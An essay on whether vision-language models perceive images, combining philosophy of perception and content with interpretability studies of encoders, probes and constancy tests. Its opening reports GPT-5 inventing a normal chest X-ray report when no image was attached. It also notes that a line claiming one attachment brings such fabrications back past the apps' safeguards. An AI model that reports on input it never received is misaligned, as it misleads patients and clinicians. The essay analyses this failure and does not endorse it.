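# What it means for an AI system to perceive, and how its perception can be checked

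## What is being asked, and how an image enters a model

To perceive is to take in sensory input in a way that presents the surroundings as having certain features. Perception can be right or wrong about those features. For example, someone who sees a straight stick as bent where it enters the water is wrong about its shape. Philosophers and psychologists developed their theories of perception with people and other animals in mind, but AI systems now take in pictures too. One common kind, the vision-language model, accepts images and text together and answers in text. People use these models to read medical scans, invoices and charts. Whether the models perceive what is in the pictures or only process the files is still disputed.

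If someone tries to send a chest X-ray to a model and the upload fails, the model receives only the typed question. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) recreated this situation in *Mirage* by asking models about pictures without attaching any. When they asked OpenAI's GPT-5, since superseded, to interpret a chest X-ray and look for anything abnormal, it returned a radiology report under the usual headings and did not mention that there was no X-ray. The report described a normal heart outline and clear lungs, with no fluid around them and no sign of a collapsed lung.

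This happens less often in chat apps than in the programming interfaces that developers use. Asadi and colleagues think this suggests that the companies have built safeguards into the apps. But adding a line such as "Number of attachments: 1" to the question was enough to bring the invented reports back.

The model saw nothing on that occasion, but its report reads just like the ones it writes when it is given an X-ray. So does the model perceive the X-ray when it does get one, or does it do much the same as before, producing likely words with the pixels as one more hint?

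Engineers and philosophers would approach that question differently. *From Perception to Cognition* (2025), a survey of vision-language models, defines perception as a model's ability to extract the relevant visual information from an image accurately and encode it in a meaningful form. On that definition, perception comes in degrees, and a well-made test of accuracy would largely measure it. A philosopher will also want to know whether the encoded information presents anything as being the case, and whether the system is perceiving something or merely working it out. Perceiving and working something out are hard to distinguish even in humans. In *The perception/cognition distinction*, Nes, Sundberg and Watzl (2021) start by treating only the extremes as clear, such as seeing a nearby tree and thinking about dinner.

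If the model does perceive, there is still the question of what it perceives. When the input is a real X-ray, the model's internal states might be about a patient's chest, a picture of a chest, or a pattern of light and dark. What a state is about affects whether it is correct. If the hospital sends another patient's film by mistake, a state about the intended patient's lungs may well be false, while a state about the pattern of light and dark is still correct.

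Reading a model's answer isn't enough to tell whether it used the image. If a patient's upload fails and the model invents a normal report, the report will still be true if the patient happens to be healthy, even though the model received no image. To find out whether an image mattered, someone has to change it and see how the answer responds, or examine what happens inside the model between the image and the answer.

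### Content, vehicle and accuracy conditions

In philosophy, the content of a state is what it represents about the world, for example that a cup is to the left of a plate. *The Contents of Perception*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes two senses of the word by comparing the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it, with the contents of a newspaper, which are what its stories convey. Most current writing about perceptual content uses the word in the newspaper sense.

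The vehicle is whatever physical or numerical state carries the content. In the newspaper's case it is ink on paper, and the same story on a screen has the same content in a different vehicle. The philosopher Frances Egan illustrates the distinction in *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* with an adding machine. Two physical states of the machine, which a user reads as 2 and 3, cause a third, which the user reads as 5. The physical states do all the causing, and they stand for numbers only under an interpretation that pairs each state with a number. In an AI model the vehicles are patterns of activations, the numbers the model computes between input and output. An engineer can know the exact value of every activation and still not know what, if anything, the activations represent.

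A state's accuracy conditions are how the world must be for the state to be accurate. The Encyclopedia's example is someone who sees a red fish without realising that they are looking in a mirror. It looks to them as if there is a red fish in front of them, so the experience is accurate only if there is one there. Light from a real red fish did reach their eyes, but the fish is behind them, so the experience is wrong. Philosophers call it misrepresentation when a state is wrong about what it is supposed to be about. Egan lists it as a widely accepted requirement that any theory of content allow for misrepresentation, because a state that could never be wrong does not represent in the way that a belief does.

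Being wrong is different from being misleading, and the distinction is important when the subject is a machine. A car in the driveway may lead a visitor to think that the neighbour is at home when she has gone out on foot. Only the visitor is mistaken, since a parked car makes no claim about anything. A pattern of activations might likewise be a reliable sign that people can read, and sometimes misread, with no content of its own. Theories of content are attempts to explain what it would take for the pattern to be more than that.

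The invented X-ray report does have accuracy conditions. "Lungs are clear" is true of a patient if and only if the patient's lungs are clear. But the words have those conditions because of how English speakers use them, and it doesn't follow that any activation that led to the words had accuracy conditions too.

Some philosophers would deny this even of human experience. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Charles Travis holds that seeing puts a piece of the surroundings before the viewer, and that the viewer can be wrong only in what they take it to be. A guest who sees two people touch hands at a dinner table may wrongly take them for lovers, but the seeing was not wrong. Anyone who applied this view to models would presumably look for mistakes in the answer, or in whatever corresponds to a judgment, and not in the encoding of the image.

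### From pixels to an answer

*BtsPruner* (2026) describes most large vision-language models as having three parts: a vision encoder, a projector and a language model. LLaVA-1.5 is old by the standards of the field, but it is a convenient example because it is open, so researchers can inspect every stage. In *Vision-language models (VLMs), explained (pt. 2)*, the cognitive scientist Sean Trott warns against assuming that findings from open models apply to the leading commercial ones, about which companies disclose less.

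Software first crops the picture to a square and resizes it. In LLaVA-1.5, the resized square is 336 by 336 pixels. The software then cuts it into patches 14 pixels on a side. Since 336 / 14 = 24, there are 24 rows of 24 patches, or 576 in all. Each patch contains 14 x 14 = 196 pixels, and each pixel is three numbers (for red, green and blue), so a patch starts out as a list of 588 numbers.

An image can lose a lot of detail before any learned part of the system processes it. Shrinking an X-ray from 2,016 pixels on a side to 336 leaves one pixel for every 36 in the original. If a hairline fracture disappears during resizing, no later stage can recover it from the image.

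The vision encoder processes the patches next. In *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on these models, Vo (2026) explains that the encoder first turns each flattened patch into a list of a standard length. It then revises the lists through a series of layers, in which each patch's list can draw on all the others. In LLaVA-1.5 the encoder is CLIP, a network trained on pairs of images and captions to match each image with its caption. It outputs 576 lists, still one per patch, but each now reflects other patches as well as its own.

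In *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2026) greyed out everything in a picture except one object. They compared the activations at that object's patches with the activations at the same patches in the full scene. The pixels in those patches were identical both times, but the average similarity in LLaVA-1.5 was only 0.57, on a scale where 1 means that two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 means that they are unrelated. The list for a patch therefore depends partly on the rest of the picture, so it is a useful simplification to say that the list stands for the patch.

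The projector, a small two-layer network in LLaVA-1.5, converts each of the encoder's lists into the format that the language model uses for words. This produces 576 visual tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) describes a simpler conversion for the user's question, in which software splits it into text tokens (words or pieces of words) and the language model assigns each token its own list of numbers. The two sets of lists then go end to end into one sequence, so with a question of 20 text tokens, the language model receives 596 lists.

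From there it writes the answer one token at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, given everything that came before:

P(next token | 576 visual tokens, question, answer so far)

The model picks a token, adds it to the sequence and repeats. It produces "Lungs are clear" this way whether or not it was given an X-ray.

A text-only language model receives only tokens from a finite vocabulary, so a scene has to be represented to it in words or other symbols. Visual tokens don't come from such a vocabulary, and their numerical values can change by any amount as the pixels change.

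Other models vary the sizes and sometimes the design. Gemma 3, an open model from Google, starts from a larger square of 896 by 896 pixels, which gives 64 x 64 = 4,096 patches. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it then averages neighbouring patches until 256 visual tokens remain, so each token covers a block of 56 by 56 pixels. Fine detail survives only if the encoder has already captured it in lists of numbers that still preserve it after averaging. The experiments in *Don't Ask the LLM* (2026) used more tokens, with up to five separately encoded groups of 576, or 2,880 for one image. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision keeps images out of the token sequence, and its language model accesses the encoded image through separate connections.

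When an image fails to upload to a model built like LLaVA, the input sequence is 576 visual tokens shorter, and the language model can continue from the question alone. (An all-black image still produces 576 visual tokens, like any other picture.) *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour to training. The usual training data pair every question with the picture it is about, so nothing in training penalises a confident answer when the picture is absent. Training also rewards using the picture only weakly, because a model that ignores it does almost as well when the wording of a question gives away most of the answer.

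To study how a model gets from pixels to an answer, researchers rely mainly on probes and causal interventions. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's activations. In *Mirage Probes*, Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) trained probes to identify answers that would have been much the same without the image. If a probe works on examples it was not trained on, the activations carry information about the property, but the model may not use that information.

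A causal intervention changes an internal state to see whether the output changes. In the version Trott describes, researchers disable a component, for instance by setting it to zero. If the answers get worse, that is evidence that the component contributed to them.

### Five cases

A definition of perception can easily be so loose that it includes everything with a sensor, or so strict that it could include only animals. Five systems, ranging from very simple to fairly complicated, help show how strict a given theory is.

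The simplest example is a thermostat. In the old mechanical kind, a metal strip bends as the room warms and at a certain point breaks the circuit that runs the heating. A candle held under the strip will turn the heating off even in a freezing room. We could say that the thermostat got the room's temperature wrong, or just as easily that the strip was hot and bent as hot strips do.

A camera with automatic white balance does something that looks more like seeing. A sheet of paper reflects much more red than blue under an old-fashioned light bulb and a more even mixture at noon, yet it should come out white in both photographs. The camera estimates the tint of the light and rescales the colours to cancel it. People do something similar without noticing, which psychologists call perceptual constancy. In *Probing Perceptual Constancy in Large Vision-Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues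 define it as keeping perceptions of objects stable while distance, angle or lighting changes the sensory input. The camera's method can fail when one colour fills the frame. If it photographs an orange wall in daylight, it may attribute the orange to the lighting and turn the wall grey.

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, usually with a score. If the list contains only household animals, the classifier will label a chest X-ray as one of them. Unlike the thermostat or a simple white-balance routine, it has learned its categories from examples, but it can't take questions as input.

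The fourth case, the vision-language model, has the most evidence behind it. It can answer questions about what is where in a picture, but it can also answer them without a picture, as GPT-5 did. Like the classifier, it mostly works with the input it is given. Trott points out that these models generally learn by associating text with images and do not explore their surroundings or seek information, with a few exceptions such as PaLM-E, a Google model built for robots.

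A robot with a camera and a gripper does have to deal with its surroundings. When it turns its head or moves its arm, the next image changes, so its input depends partly on its own actions. It can also fail in a way that the other four can't. If it misjudges a cup's position by a few centimetres, its gripper misses the cup.

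## Perceiving, detecting, judging and experiencing

When a room warms up, a thermostat switches off the heating and a person takes off a jumper. Most people would say that the person perceives the warmth and the thermostat only detects it. Perceiving also differs from judging, because a person can look at a thermometer and conclude that the room is warm without feeling the warmth. Philosophers disagree about whether perceiving has to be conscious. A machine could therefore meet one of these criteria for perceiving without meeting another.

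### Detecting or perceiving

Tyler Burge's *Origins of Objectivity* (2010) offers an influential account of how perceiving differs from detecting. Burge begins with a problem about vision. A square table casts a trapezoid on the retina of someone sitting beside it, and a trapezoidal table could cast the same image from another angle. Philosophers call the retinal image the proximal stimulus and the table the distal one. Many distal causes fit any one proximal pattern, so the pattern alone doesn't determine which of them is present. The visual system selects one through automatic processes that favour likely causes. Tables rarely change shape as people walk round them, so the walker sees one square table rather than a series of trapezoids.

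That is shape constancy. Burge argues that constancies like it are enough to make a sensory system a perceptual one, and he conjectures that no system perceives without them. Adams and Maher, in *Constancy Mechanisms and the Normativity of Perception*, reconstruct his reasoning roughly as follows:

1. A constancy mechanism has the function of indicating something distal, such as the shape of a table, and not something proximal, such as the shape of a retinal image.
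2. Anything with that function can distinguish what depends on the perceiver from what does not.
3. Distinguishing those is akin to distinguishing appearance from reality.
4. Anything that can distinguish appearance from reality has states that can be accurate or inaccurate.
5. So the states that constancy mechanisms produce can be accurate or inaccurate, as perceptions are.

Frogs illustrate the first step. Early researchers found cells in the frog's retina that respond to small dark moving spots, and nicknamed them "bug detectors". Later experiments showed that frogs usually ignore a small spot on the retina if a large, distant object causes it, but respond to a large spot if the cause is small and close. Their feeding response depends more on the size of the object than on the size of its image. Shivering, by contrast, has the function of indicating a drop in the body's core temperature,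 which is a fact about the animal itself. Burge thinks we can fully explain such responses without calling them accurate or inaccurate.

A camera's white balance is a harder case. Suppose that a grey patch under warm light reads 180 for red, 150 for green and 120 for blue, and that the whole picture averages the same three values. A simple routine assumes that scenes average out to grey, so it scales each channel to the mean of the three, which is 150:

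- red: 180 × 150/180 = 150
- green: 150 × 150/150 = 150
- blue: 120 × 150/120 = 150

The patch comes out grey. Under bluish light it might read 120, 150 and 180, and the routine would again return 150 three times. Very different inputs give the same output, which matches the colour of the patch rather than the colour of the light reaching the sensor. The same arithmetic turns the orange wall grey, because in daylight the wall might also read 180, 150 and 120.

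By the five steps, the camera now seems to perceive the patch, and a critic could object that Burge's criterion counts too much as perception. Burge could reply that a perceptual state, on his view, singles out a particular thing and attributes a property to it, whereas the camera multiplies every pixel by the same three numbers without singling out the patch. He also holds that perceptions are states of a whole individual, which uses them to find food, get around and avoid danger. And he would probably say that the three multiplications already explain everything the camera does, so calling the result accurate adds nothing to the explanation.

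This last reply could backfire, because part of human colour constancy may have a similarly simple explanation. If a white sheet next to the grey patch reads 240, 200 and 160 under the warm light, the patch reads exactly 0.75 times as much in every channel. Under the bluish light the sheet reads 160, 200 and 240, and the ratio is again 0.75. *Human-Aligned Evaluation of a Pixel-wise DNN Color Constancy Model* (2026) cites experiments by Foster and Nascimento in which the corresponding ratios in the eye's cone cells stayed nearly the same as the light changed. The paper also notes that people judge the colour of the lighting badly even when they judge surface colours well, so they probably don't estimate the tint and cancel it, as the camera does. If an eye can achieve some constancy by registering a ratio already present in the light, then constancy seems less like the boundary between registering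 and perceiving.

Adams and Maher object to the argument's step about appearance and reality. They point out that the retinal image is just as real as the table. It could be a mere appearance only if it represented the table as being some way, and Burge denies that retinal images represent anything. Burge might drop the talk of appearances and say only that the table, not the retina, determines whether the state is right. But shivering is similar, because whether an animal is shivering is a separate question from whether its core temperature has really dropped. Adams and Maher see no reason why it should matter that the table is outside the body and the core temperature is inside it.

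They also argue that a state can be inaccurate in its own right only if it belongs to a system that can respond to its own errors. A window that ought to be shut can't shut itself, so the standard it fails to meet is somebody else's. Constancy mechanisms often get size wrong in regular ways, and can't correct these errors by themselves. Adams and Maher suggest that vervet monkeys might meet the condition, since there is some evidence that adults punish infants for false alarm calls and reward correct ones. Burge would presumably answer that they ask too much, and that an animal can see something wrongly without any means of finding out. I think he is right, at least about animals. In AI, an outside procedure corrects a network's errors during training by adjusting its weights. If the weights then stay fixed, the vision encoder can't respond to its own errors, so it fails the requirement just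 as the window does.

It is also unclear which constancies count. Salmon find their way back to their home stream largely by smell, even though the water's chemistry keeps changing. Burge denies that they perceive the stream this way, because as far as anyone knows their sense of smell has no state that specifies both the direction and the distance of anything. That test suits vision well, but it is not obvious why smell should have to meet it. Schulte (2021), in *The nature of perceptual constancies*, argues that the standard definitions of constancy are not detailed enough to settle the dispute over Burge's criterion, and offers a fuller one.

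Sun and colleagues gave 155 vision-language models more than 200 tests of constancy. The models averaged 72% for shape, 59% for colour and 58% for size. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, both since superseded, scored above 90% overall, while some small open models scored below 20%. On average, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in parameters.

The scores don't show where the constancy comes from. A model may call a tilted plate round because it recovered the shape from the image, or because it learned in training that plates are round. Sun and colleagues similarly question whether the models have genuine constancy or only a by-product of training on so much data. Burge requires the constancy to occur in sensory processing, so a correct answer in words is weak evidence for it.

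### Picking out an object

If perceiving involves singling out a particular thing, a vision network has to treat some patches of an image as parts of the same thing. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025), in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, looked for signs of this in several networks of the general type that LLaVA-1.5 uses as its encoder. They used photographs in which people had already outlined the objects. For pairs of patches from the same photograph, they trained a probe to predict from the network's activations whether both belonged to one object:

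P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here x and y are the two patches' lists of numbers. The probe learns W, a grid of weights, and b, a single number, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The formula multiplies numbers from one list by numbers from the other, so the probe can pick up relations between patches. A probe that only added up weighted numbers did worse.

Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always answered "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The networks differed a good deal in how far above that they got:

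| Network | What it learned to do in training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Give consistent outputs for different views of an image | 90.2% |
| DINOv2-Giant | Same | 88.8% |
| DINOv2-Base | Same | 87.5% |
| DINOv2-Small | Same | 86.7% |
| Supervised ViT-L | Predict labels that people gave to images | 84.2% |
| CLIP ViT-L | Match images with captions | 82.9% |
| MAE ViT-L | Fill in hidden parts of an image | 76.3% |

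The low score for MAE suggests that networks of this type don't automatically group patches well, and that the training makes a large difference. CLIP, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, is the most relevant one here. Its probe was wrong on 17.1% of pairs, whereas always answering "different" would be wrong on 27.4%.

Li and colleagues also tested DINOv2 on a picture with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. Through the middle layers, the probe got better at identifying which patches belonged to which car. In later layers it grouped the red cars together, as if the network still represented the type of object but no longer which individual it was.

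To find out whether the network uses the signal, the researchers shuffled it among the patches of each image at one layer of DINOv2. They then measured how well the regions that a program marked out from the activations overlapped with the true regions. The overlap fell from 35.1% to 28.2% for individual objects, and from 44.1% to 39.2% for kinds of thing. When they instead gave every patch the average signal for its true object, the overlap for individual objects rose to 37.0%. These results suggest that the network makes some use of the signal. But the researchers assumed that their probe cleanly separates the signal from everything else in a patch's activations, and shuffling may have damaged other information too. They say that they have not established a causal link between grouping and performance.

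A high average can also come mostly from easy pairs. Two patches of the same object usually lie close together, and a probe can do well by linking neighbours. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, therefore measured how the probe's answer changed with the distance d between two patches of one object. The probability that the probe assigned to "same object" fell roughly along this curve:

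P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c

λ sets how fast the first term shrinks with distance, and c is the floor that remains however far apart the patches are. For CLIP, λ was about 7.6 patches, so the first term halves about every five patches, and the floor was about 0.42. These values come from one layer and one probe, and Singal warns that the exact value of λ depends on how one measures it. In DINOv3, a newer relative of DINOv2, the probability for the largest objects dropped from 0.74 for patches less than three apart to 0.50 for patches more than 22 apart.

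Some of this decline is unsurprising, as Singal says, because neighbouring patches tend to look alike. The floor is more informative because it seems to reflect what kind of thing the patches show. The probe was 12 to 13 percentage points worse at telling apart patches from different objects of the same kind, such as two chairs, than patches from objects of different kinds. When patches were compared only by how similar their lists were, the gap was about half that size or less. So if a picture shows two large chairs, the network's activations link each patch firmly to its neighbours and mark it as part of a chair, but they indicate much less clearly which chair the far leg belongs to. This goes well beyond white balance, but it falls short of what Burge means when he says that perception singles out particulars.

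The other cases are easier to classify. A thermostat's strip responds to its own temperature, whatever the cause, so it has no constancy. An image classifier may return "cat" for cats in many kinds of light and from many angles, but it labels the whole picture without locating the cat. A robot that keeps track of a cup's position and size while its camera moves has the states specifying direction and distance that Burge thinks salmon lack. It comes closest to meeting his criteria, unless he requires the function to be biological.

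### Perceiving or judging

Someone who sees a face usually judges at once that there is a face in front of them. Block (2023) argues in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* that the seeing and the judging are different kinds of state, even when they have much the same content. He says they differ in format, which is the structure of the representation that carries the content. He holds that perception is by its nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional, while thought need not be any of these.

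An iconic representation is somewhat like a picture or a mercury thermometer, because differences in the representation mirror differences in what it represents. A state is nonconceptual if it doesn't use concepts, which for Block are representations that play a role in thinking and reasoning. It is nonpropositional if it lacks the structure of a statement. People can believe that a ball is not red, or that it is either red or green, but they can't see it as not red or as red-or-green.

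Brain damage sometimes impairs perception but leaves the related concepts intact. Block mentions an engineering geologist who could no longer recognise the digits from 2 to 9 by sight but could still do mental arithmetic. He invented new symbols for the eight digits and set up his computer to display them so that he could keep working. He evidently still had the concepts of the numbers but had lost a way of seeing the numerals.

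In *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, Gross lists four signs that Block uses to recognise perception in experiments. The first is adaptation, as when stationary rocks seem to drift upwards after someone has stared at a waterfall. The second is rivalry, in which people shown a different picture in each eye see first one and then the other. The third is that an odd item can pop out from a crowd, and the fourth is that people see contours that nobody has drawn. *Seeing fast and thinking slow*, a review of Block's book in *Science*, asks whether these signs carry over to artificial systems. The question is fair, since a network could represent a scene in much the way Block describes without ever adapting to it. Block says he is less sure of his claims about robots than of his claims about living perceivers.

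The main objection, which Hill (2024) argues for in *On Block's delineation of the border between seeing and thinking*, is that much of cognition also depends on iconic representations. Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, gives the example of hummingbirds, which have to work out when a flower they have emptied will be worth another visit. If a flower refills at two units an hour and the bird drained it three hours ago, it should hold about six units. Beck thinks the bird can work this out using magnitudes that function like the level in a thermometer, without anything like a sentence. The flower is out of sight, so the bird isn't perceiving the nectar. Finding that a state is iconic therefore doesn't establish whether it is perception or thought.

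Block allows for some such cases by saying that thought can put perceptual material in a "cognitive envelope". Beck compares this to the sentence "My grandmother looks like this", followed by a picture. He replies that hummingbirds, and probably human infants, have no sentence to put around the picture. On Beck's reading, Block has distinguished propositional thought from everything simpler, but still has to explain how perception differs from the simpler kinds of thought.

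Beck himself proposes that perception depends on the present stimulus. Seeing lasts only while light on the retina sustains it, so people can't see in the dark, though they can still think and imagine there. Someone who looks at Times Square and then closes their eyes stops seeing it but can go on making judgments about it. He now thinks that people can use a single capacity both to perceive, when a stimulus sustains it, and to imagine, when none does.

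The vision encoder is the part of a vision-language model that best fits Block's description of perception. Its output keeps the layout of the image, patch by patch, and has no obvious way to encode "not red". The fit is imperfect, because each patch's list of numbers also reflects the rest of the picture, and because training on captions pushes the encoder towards categories that people have words for. The written answer clearly belongs with judgment. Between the two, the language model receives 576 visual tokens joined to a question in words, which is much like the sentence about the grandmother with a picture in the blank. If any sentence-like part is enough to make the whole combination cognitive, then perception ends before the language model starts processing.

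By Beck's test, the line falls elsewhere, and its position depends on what counts as the stimulus. Suppose a user uploads a photograph, deletes the original and asks ten questions about it. In a design like LLaVA's, the encoder needs to process the pixels only once, and the language model can answer all ten questions from the visual tokens. If the visual tokens are the stimulus, the model is still perceiving when it gives the later answers, but if the pixels are, it is doing something more like remembering. The radiology report that GPT-5 wrote without an X-ray fails the test on either reading, because there was no image to sustain a perception.

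An image classifier doesn't reason with its labels. Block thinks perception can categorise without concepts, and in his terms the classifier could too. A robot might steer its gripper directly from the encoder's output, without making a judgment, or it might first write a plan in words. The thermostat and the camera have nothing like a judgment.

A model that takes only text doesn't seem to perceive anything. Beck remarks that seeing the word "red" is not the same as seeing red. If someone types that a cup is to the left of a plate, the model receives a report from a person who may have perceived the cup, and at best it understands the report. It doesn't seem to perceive the words either, because it doesn't have to recognise them across different appearances. A person reading a handwritten note recognises the same letter in many different shapes, and so does a vision-language model reading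 a street sign in a photograph, but a text-only model receives the token for "red" as the same item from a fixed vocabulary every time.

A stream of sensor readings is less clear-cut. If a thermometer sends its readings to the model as digits every second, the room is causing the input at that moment, which fits Beck's test. But digits are not at all iconic, so Block would presumably call the model's processing of them thinking.

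### Perceiving or experiencing

After damage to the primary visual cortex, some people say they see nothing in part of their visual field. Yet when experimenters press them to guess where a light is, or which way something is moving, some do far better than chance. Psychologists call this blindsight. Many philosophers take it as evidence that people can perceive things without experiencing them.

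Zięba (2026), in *Having Things in View*, collects further evidence from people with normal sight. Viewers can pick up what kind of thing a picture shows, such as an animal, within 120 to 150 milliseconds, but according to the studies he cites, awareness begins no earlier than 180 milliseconds. Viewers can also move their eyes towards the right picture before they are aware of it. In another experiment, researchers prevented people from consciously seeing pictures of naked bodies. The pictures still attracted or repelled the viewers' attention, depending on their gender and sexual orientation.

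Sceptics such as Ian Phillips have two replies. The people in these studies may have been dimly or briefly conscious of what they saw. If they weren't, the sceptics argue, then they didn't perceive it, because what happened in them only triggered something like a reflex and could not guide what they did as whole people. Zięba finds these replies reasonable but inconclusive. The timing results seem to me harder to dismiss than the others, since moving one's eyes to the picture one was asked to find doesn't look much like a reflex. But they depend on an estimate of when awareness starts, and researchers don't agree on what awareness is.

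The dispute matters most for relational theories of perception. On these theories, a person who sees a pig stands in a relation to the pig itself, and the pig's own pinkness is part of what the experience is like. Some relationalists, such as Bill Brewer and John Campbell, treat this relation as a basic form of conscious acquaintance. If they are right, unconscious perception is a contradiction in terms. Most representational theories allow unconscious perception, because a state can represent the surroundings as being some way whether or not it is conscious. Block discusses conscious and unconscious perception together for much of his book, and leaves consciousness to a late chapter.

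Relational theories also don't have to link perception to consciousness. Zięba develops a version in which perceiving is only a relation between a thing with a mind and an object, and this relation makes the object available for judgment and action. He claims that this version is coherent and fits the evidence for unconscious perception, but not that it is the best theory.

Nobody knows whether present AI systems are conscious, and estimates depend heavily on their starting assumptions. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) built a statistical model that combines someone's confidence in different theories of consciousness with evidence about a particular system. For current language models, the estimated probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8 under different assumptions. They present this spread as a measure of how much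 the assumptions matter and warn against reading it as an established range.

On the view that perceiving is conscious acquaintance, those numbers put a ceiling on any claim that a model perceives:

P(the model perceives) ≤ P(the model is conscious)

If perceiving requires consciousness, someone who gives a vision-language model a 1% chance of being conscious can give it at most a 1% chance of perceiving an X-ray, however well it reads X-rays. A representational view has no such limit, and researchers can study constancy, grouping and the use of the image without settling whether the model is conscious. On Zięba's version of relationalism, the model could perceive the X-ray without being conscious of it, but it would need a mind of some kind, with judgments that the X-ray could be relevant to.

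Researchers begin studying people's experience by asking about it, but asking a model can't settle whether it experiences anything. When a patient with blindsight says they see nothing, the statement carries weight because people are usually right about whether they can see something. GPT-5 described the lungs in an X-ray that it had never received. If it had added that it could see them clearly, that would have been no evidence of experience, and the same statement is not much better evidence when a model does receive the X-ray.

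## What makes an internal state about something

Suppose one pattern of activations in a network is strong when a picture shows a horse and weak when it doesn't. On the simplest account, the pattern is about horses because it correlates with them. Smoke similarly correlates with fire, whether or not anyone interprets the smoke. The account therefore appealed to philosophers who wanted to explain how a brain state can be about something without assuming an interpreter who already has thoughts.

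The correlation account has trouble explaining error. When someone looks out of the window at night and takes a cow for a horse, the brain state that usually goes with horses is active, and it seems to be wrong. But that state evidently correlates with cows at night as well as with horses. If a state is about whatever it correlates with, this one is about horses or cows at night, so it is correct. Any mistake can become part of the meaning in this way, so the state can never be wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or".

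An invented image classifier shows the problem in numbers. People have labelled thousands of photographs of farm animals, and a network has learned to predict the labels. One unit inside it, the "horse unit", is active for 1,000 of the training photographs:

| What the photograph shows | Its label | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | Horse | 960 |
| Mule | Horse (the labeller's mistake) | 30 |
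| Cow in bad light | Cow | 10 |

P(horse | active) = 960/1,000 = 0.96

P(horse, mule or badly lit cow | active) = 1

The unit's activity is a perfect sign that a horse, mule or cow is present, but an imperfect sign that a horse is. Correlation alone therefore can't show that the unit is about horses and that its responses to mules and cows are errors.

### Giving the state a job

A heart that stops beating has failed, because its function is to pump blood. Smoke can't fail in this way because it has no function. If an internal state had the function of indicating horses, it too could fail, and a mistake would be a kind of malfunction.

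Fred Dretske proposed that an internal state gets its function through learning. If a young bird gets food when it pecks at flies, a state that indicates flies gradually comes to control its pecking. The state then has the function of indicating flies, because it came to control pecking by indicating them. If it later makes the bird peck at a drifting seed, it has misrepresented the seed as a fly.

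Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, argues that Dretske faces a dilemma about how reliable the state must be during learning. Dretske's early work requires perfect reliability, or P(F | N) = 1, where N is the internal state and F is what it indicates. If mules and badly lit cows also activated the horse unit during training, it would then indicate "horse, mule or badly lit cow". After training, it could still be wrong about a zebra, but not about anything that activated it during training. Buckner finds the requirement of perfect reliability unrealistic because learners make plenty of mistakes during training.

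If a state need only be an imperfectly reliable sign of its content, too many contents qualify. The bird's state is a fairly good sign of houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, and all of these go with food to some degree. For the classifier, 990 of the 1,000 photographs carry the label "horse", so the unit is a better sign of the label than of the animal. The label is also the only thing the training procedure compares with the network's output. On Dretske's theory, the unit's job seems to be to indicate what a labeller would write.

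Ruth Millikan looked at what a state does rather than what causes it. Her theory is a leading version of teleosemantics, on which a state's content depends on what selection or learning shaped it to do. Papineau (2016), in *Teleosemantics*, explains the idea with vervet monkeys, which have separate alarm calls for leopards, eagles and snakes. A monkey that hears the eagle call looks up. The monkey that calls is the producer of the signal, and the monkey that looks up is the consumer. In general terms:

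1. A consumer responds to a representation R with behaviour B.
2. The consumer has the function of achieving some end E.
3. C is the condition that ensures that B leads to E.
4. R therefore represents C.

Looking up helps a monkey escape an eagle, so the call that makes it look up means that there is an eagle. Even if clouds and aeroplanes caused most of the calls, as Papineau supposes for the sake of argument, those calls would still be false alarms, because looking up at a cloud doesn't help the monkey. A state can therefore keep its content even if it is wrong most of the time. The producer and consumer of a signal can also be parts of one brain, as when one part of the visual system detects edges and another assembles them into objects.

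Jerry Fodor objected that a state's function doesn't settle what the state is about. A frog snaps at small dark moving things, and the snap is useful only if the frog catches a fly, swallows it and gets nutrients from it. The frog's state might then mean "fly", "stomach filler" or "nutrients". Papineau replies that each part of an animal has its own function. The heart has done its job if it pumps, even if the lungs fail and oxygen doesn't circulate. Similarly, the system that controls the frog's tongue has done its job once the tongue catches the fly, whatever happens in the stomach.

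What the classifier's horse unit is about depends on the consumer, meaning the system that uses the unit's activity. The network's later layers use it to produce a label, and training shaped them to match the labels that people gave, so they succeed when a person labelled the picture "horse". If a farmer connects the classifier to a gate that releases horse feed, the gate succeeds when a horse is at the trough, which sounds more like the content we wanted. But the gate plays no part in shaping the unit unless somebody retrains the network according to which animals got fed.

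Paul Pietroski imagines creatures called kimu, whose one enemy, the snorf, hunts them at dawn. A mutation makes some kimu approach red things. These kimu climb hills at dawn to look at the sunrise, and the snorf can't follow them uphill, so the mutation spreads. By Millikan's method, the state that red things cause in a kimu means something like "no snorf here". Pietroski thinks this is plainly wrong, because the kimu detects red. Papineau answers that if the kimu could also use the state to find apples or avoid blood, success in all those tasks would depend on something being red, and then the state would mean red. It is harder to say that a state with only one use is about colour.

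On Papineau's answer, the encoder of a vision-language model has an advantage over the classifier, because the language model uses one set of visual tokens to answer questions about colour, number, position and much else. If a state contributes to many kinds of answer, and the presence of a horse makes them all correct, then "horse" explains the state's success better than any one label does.

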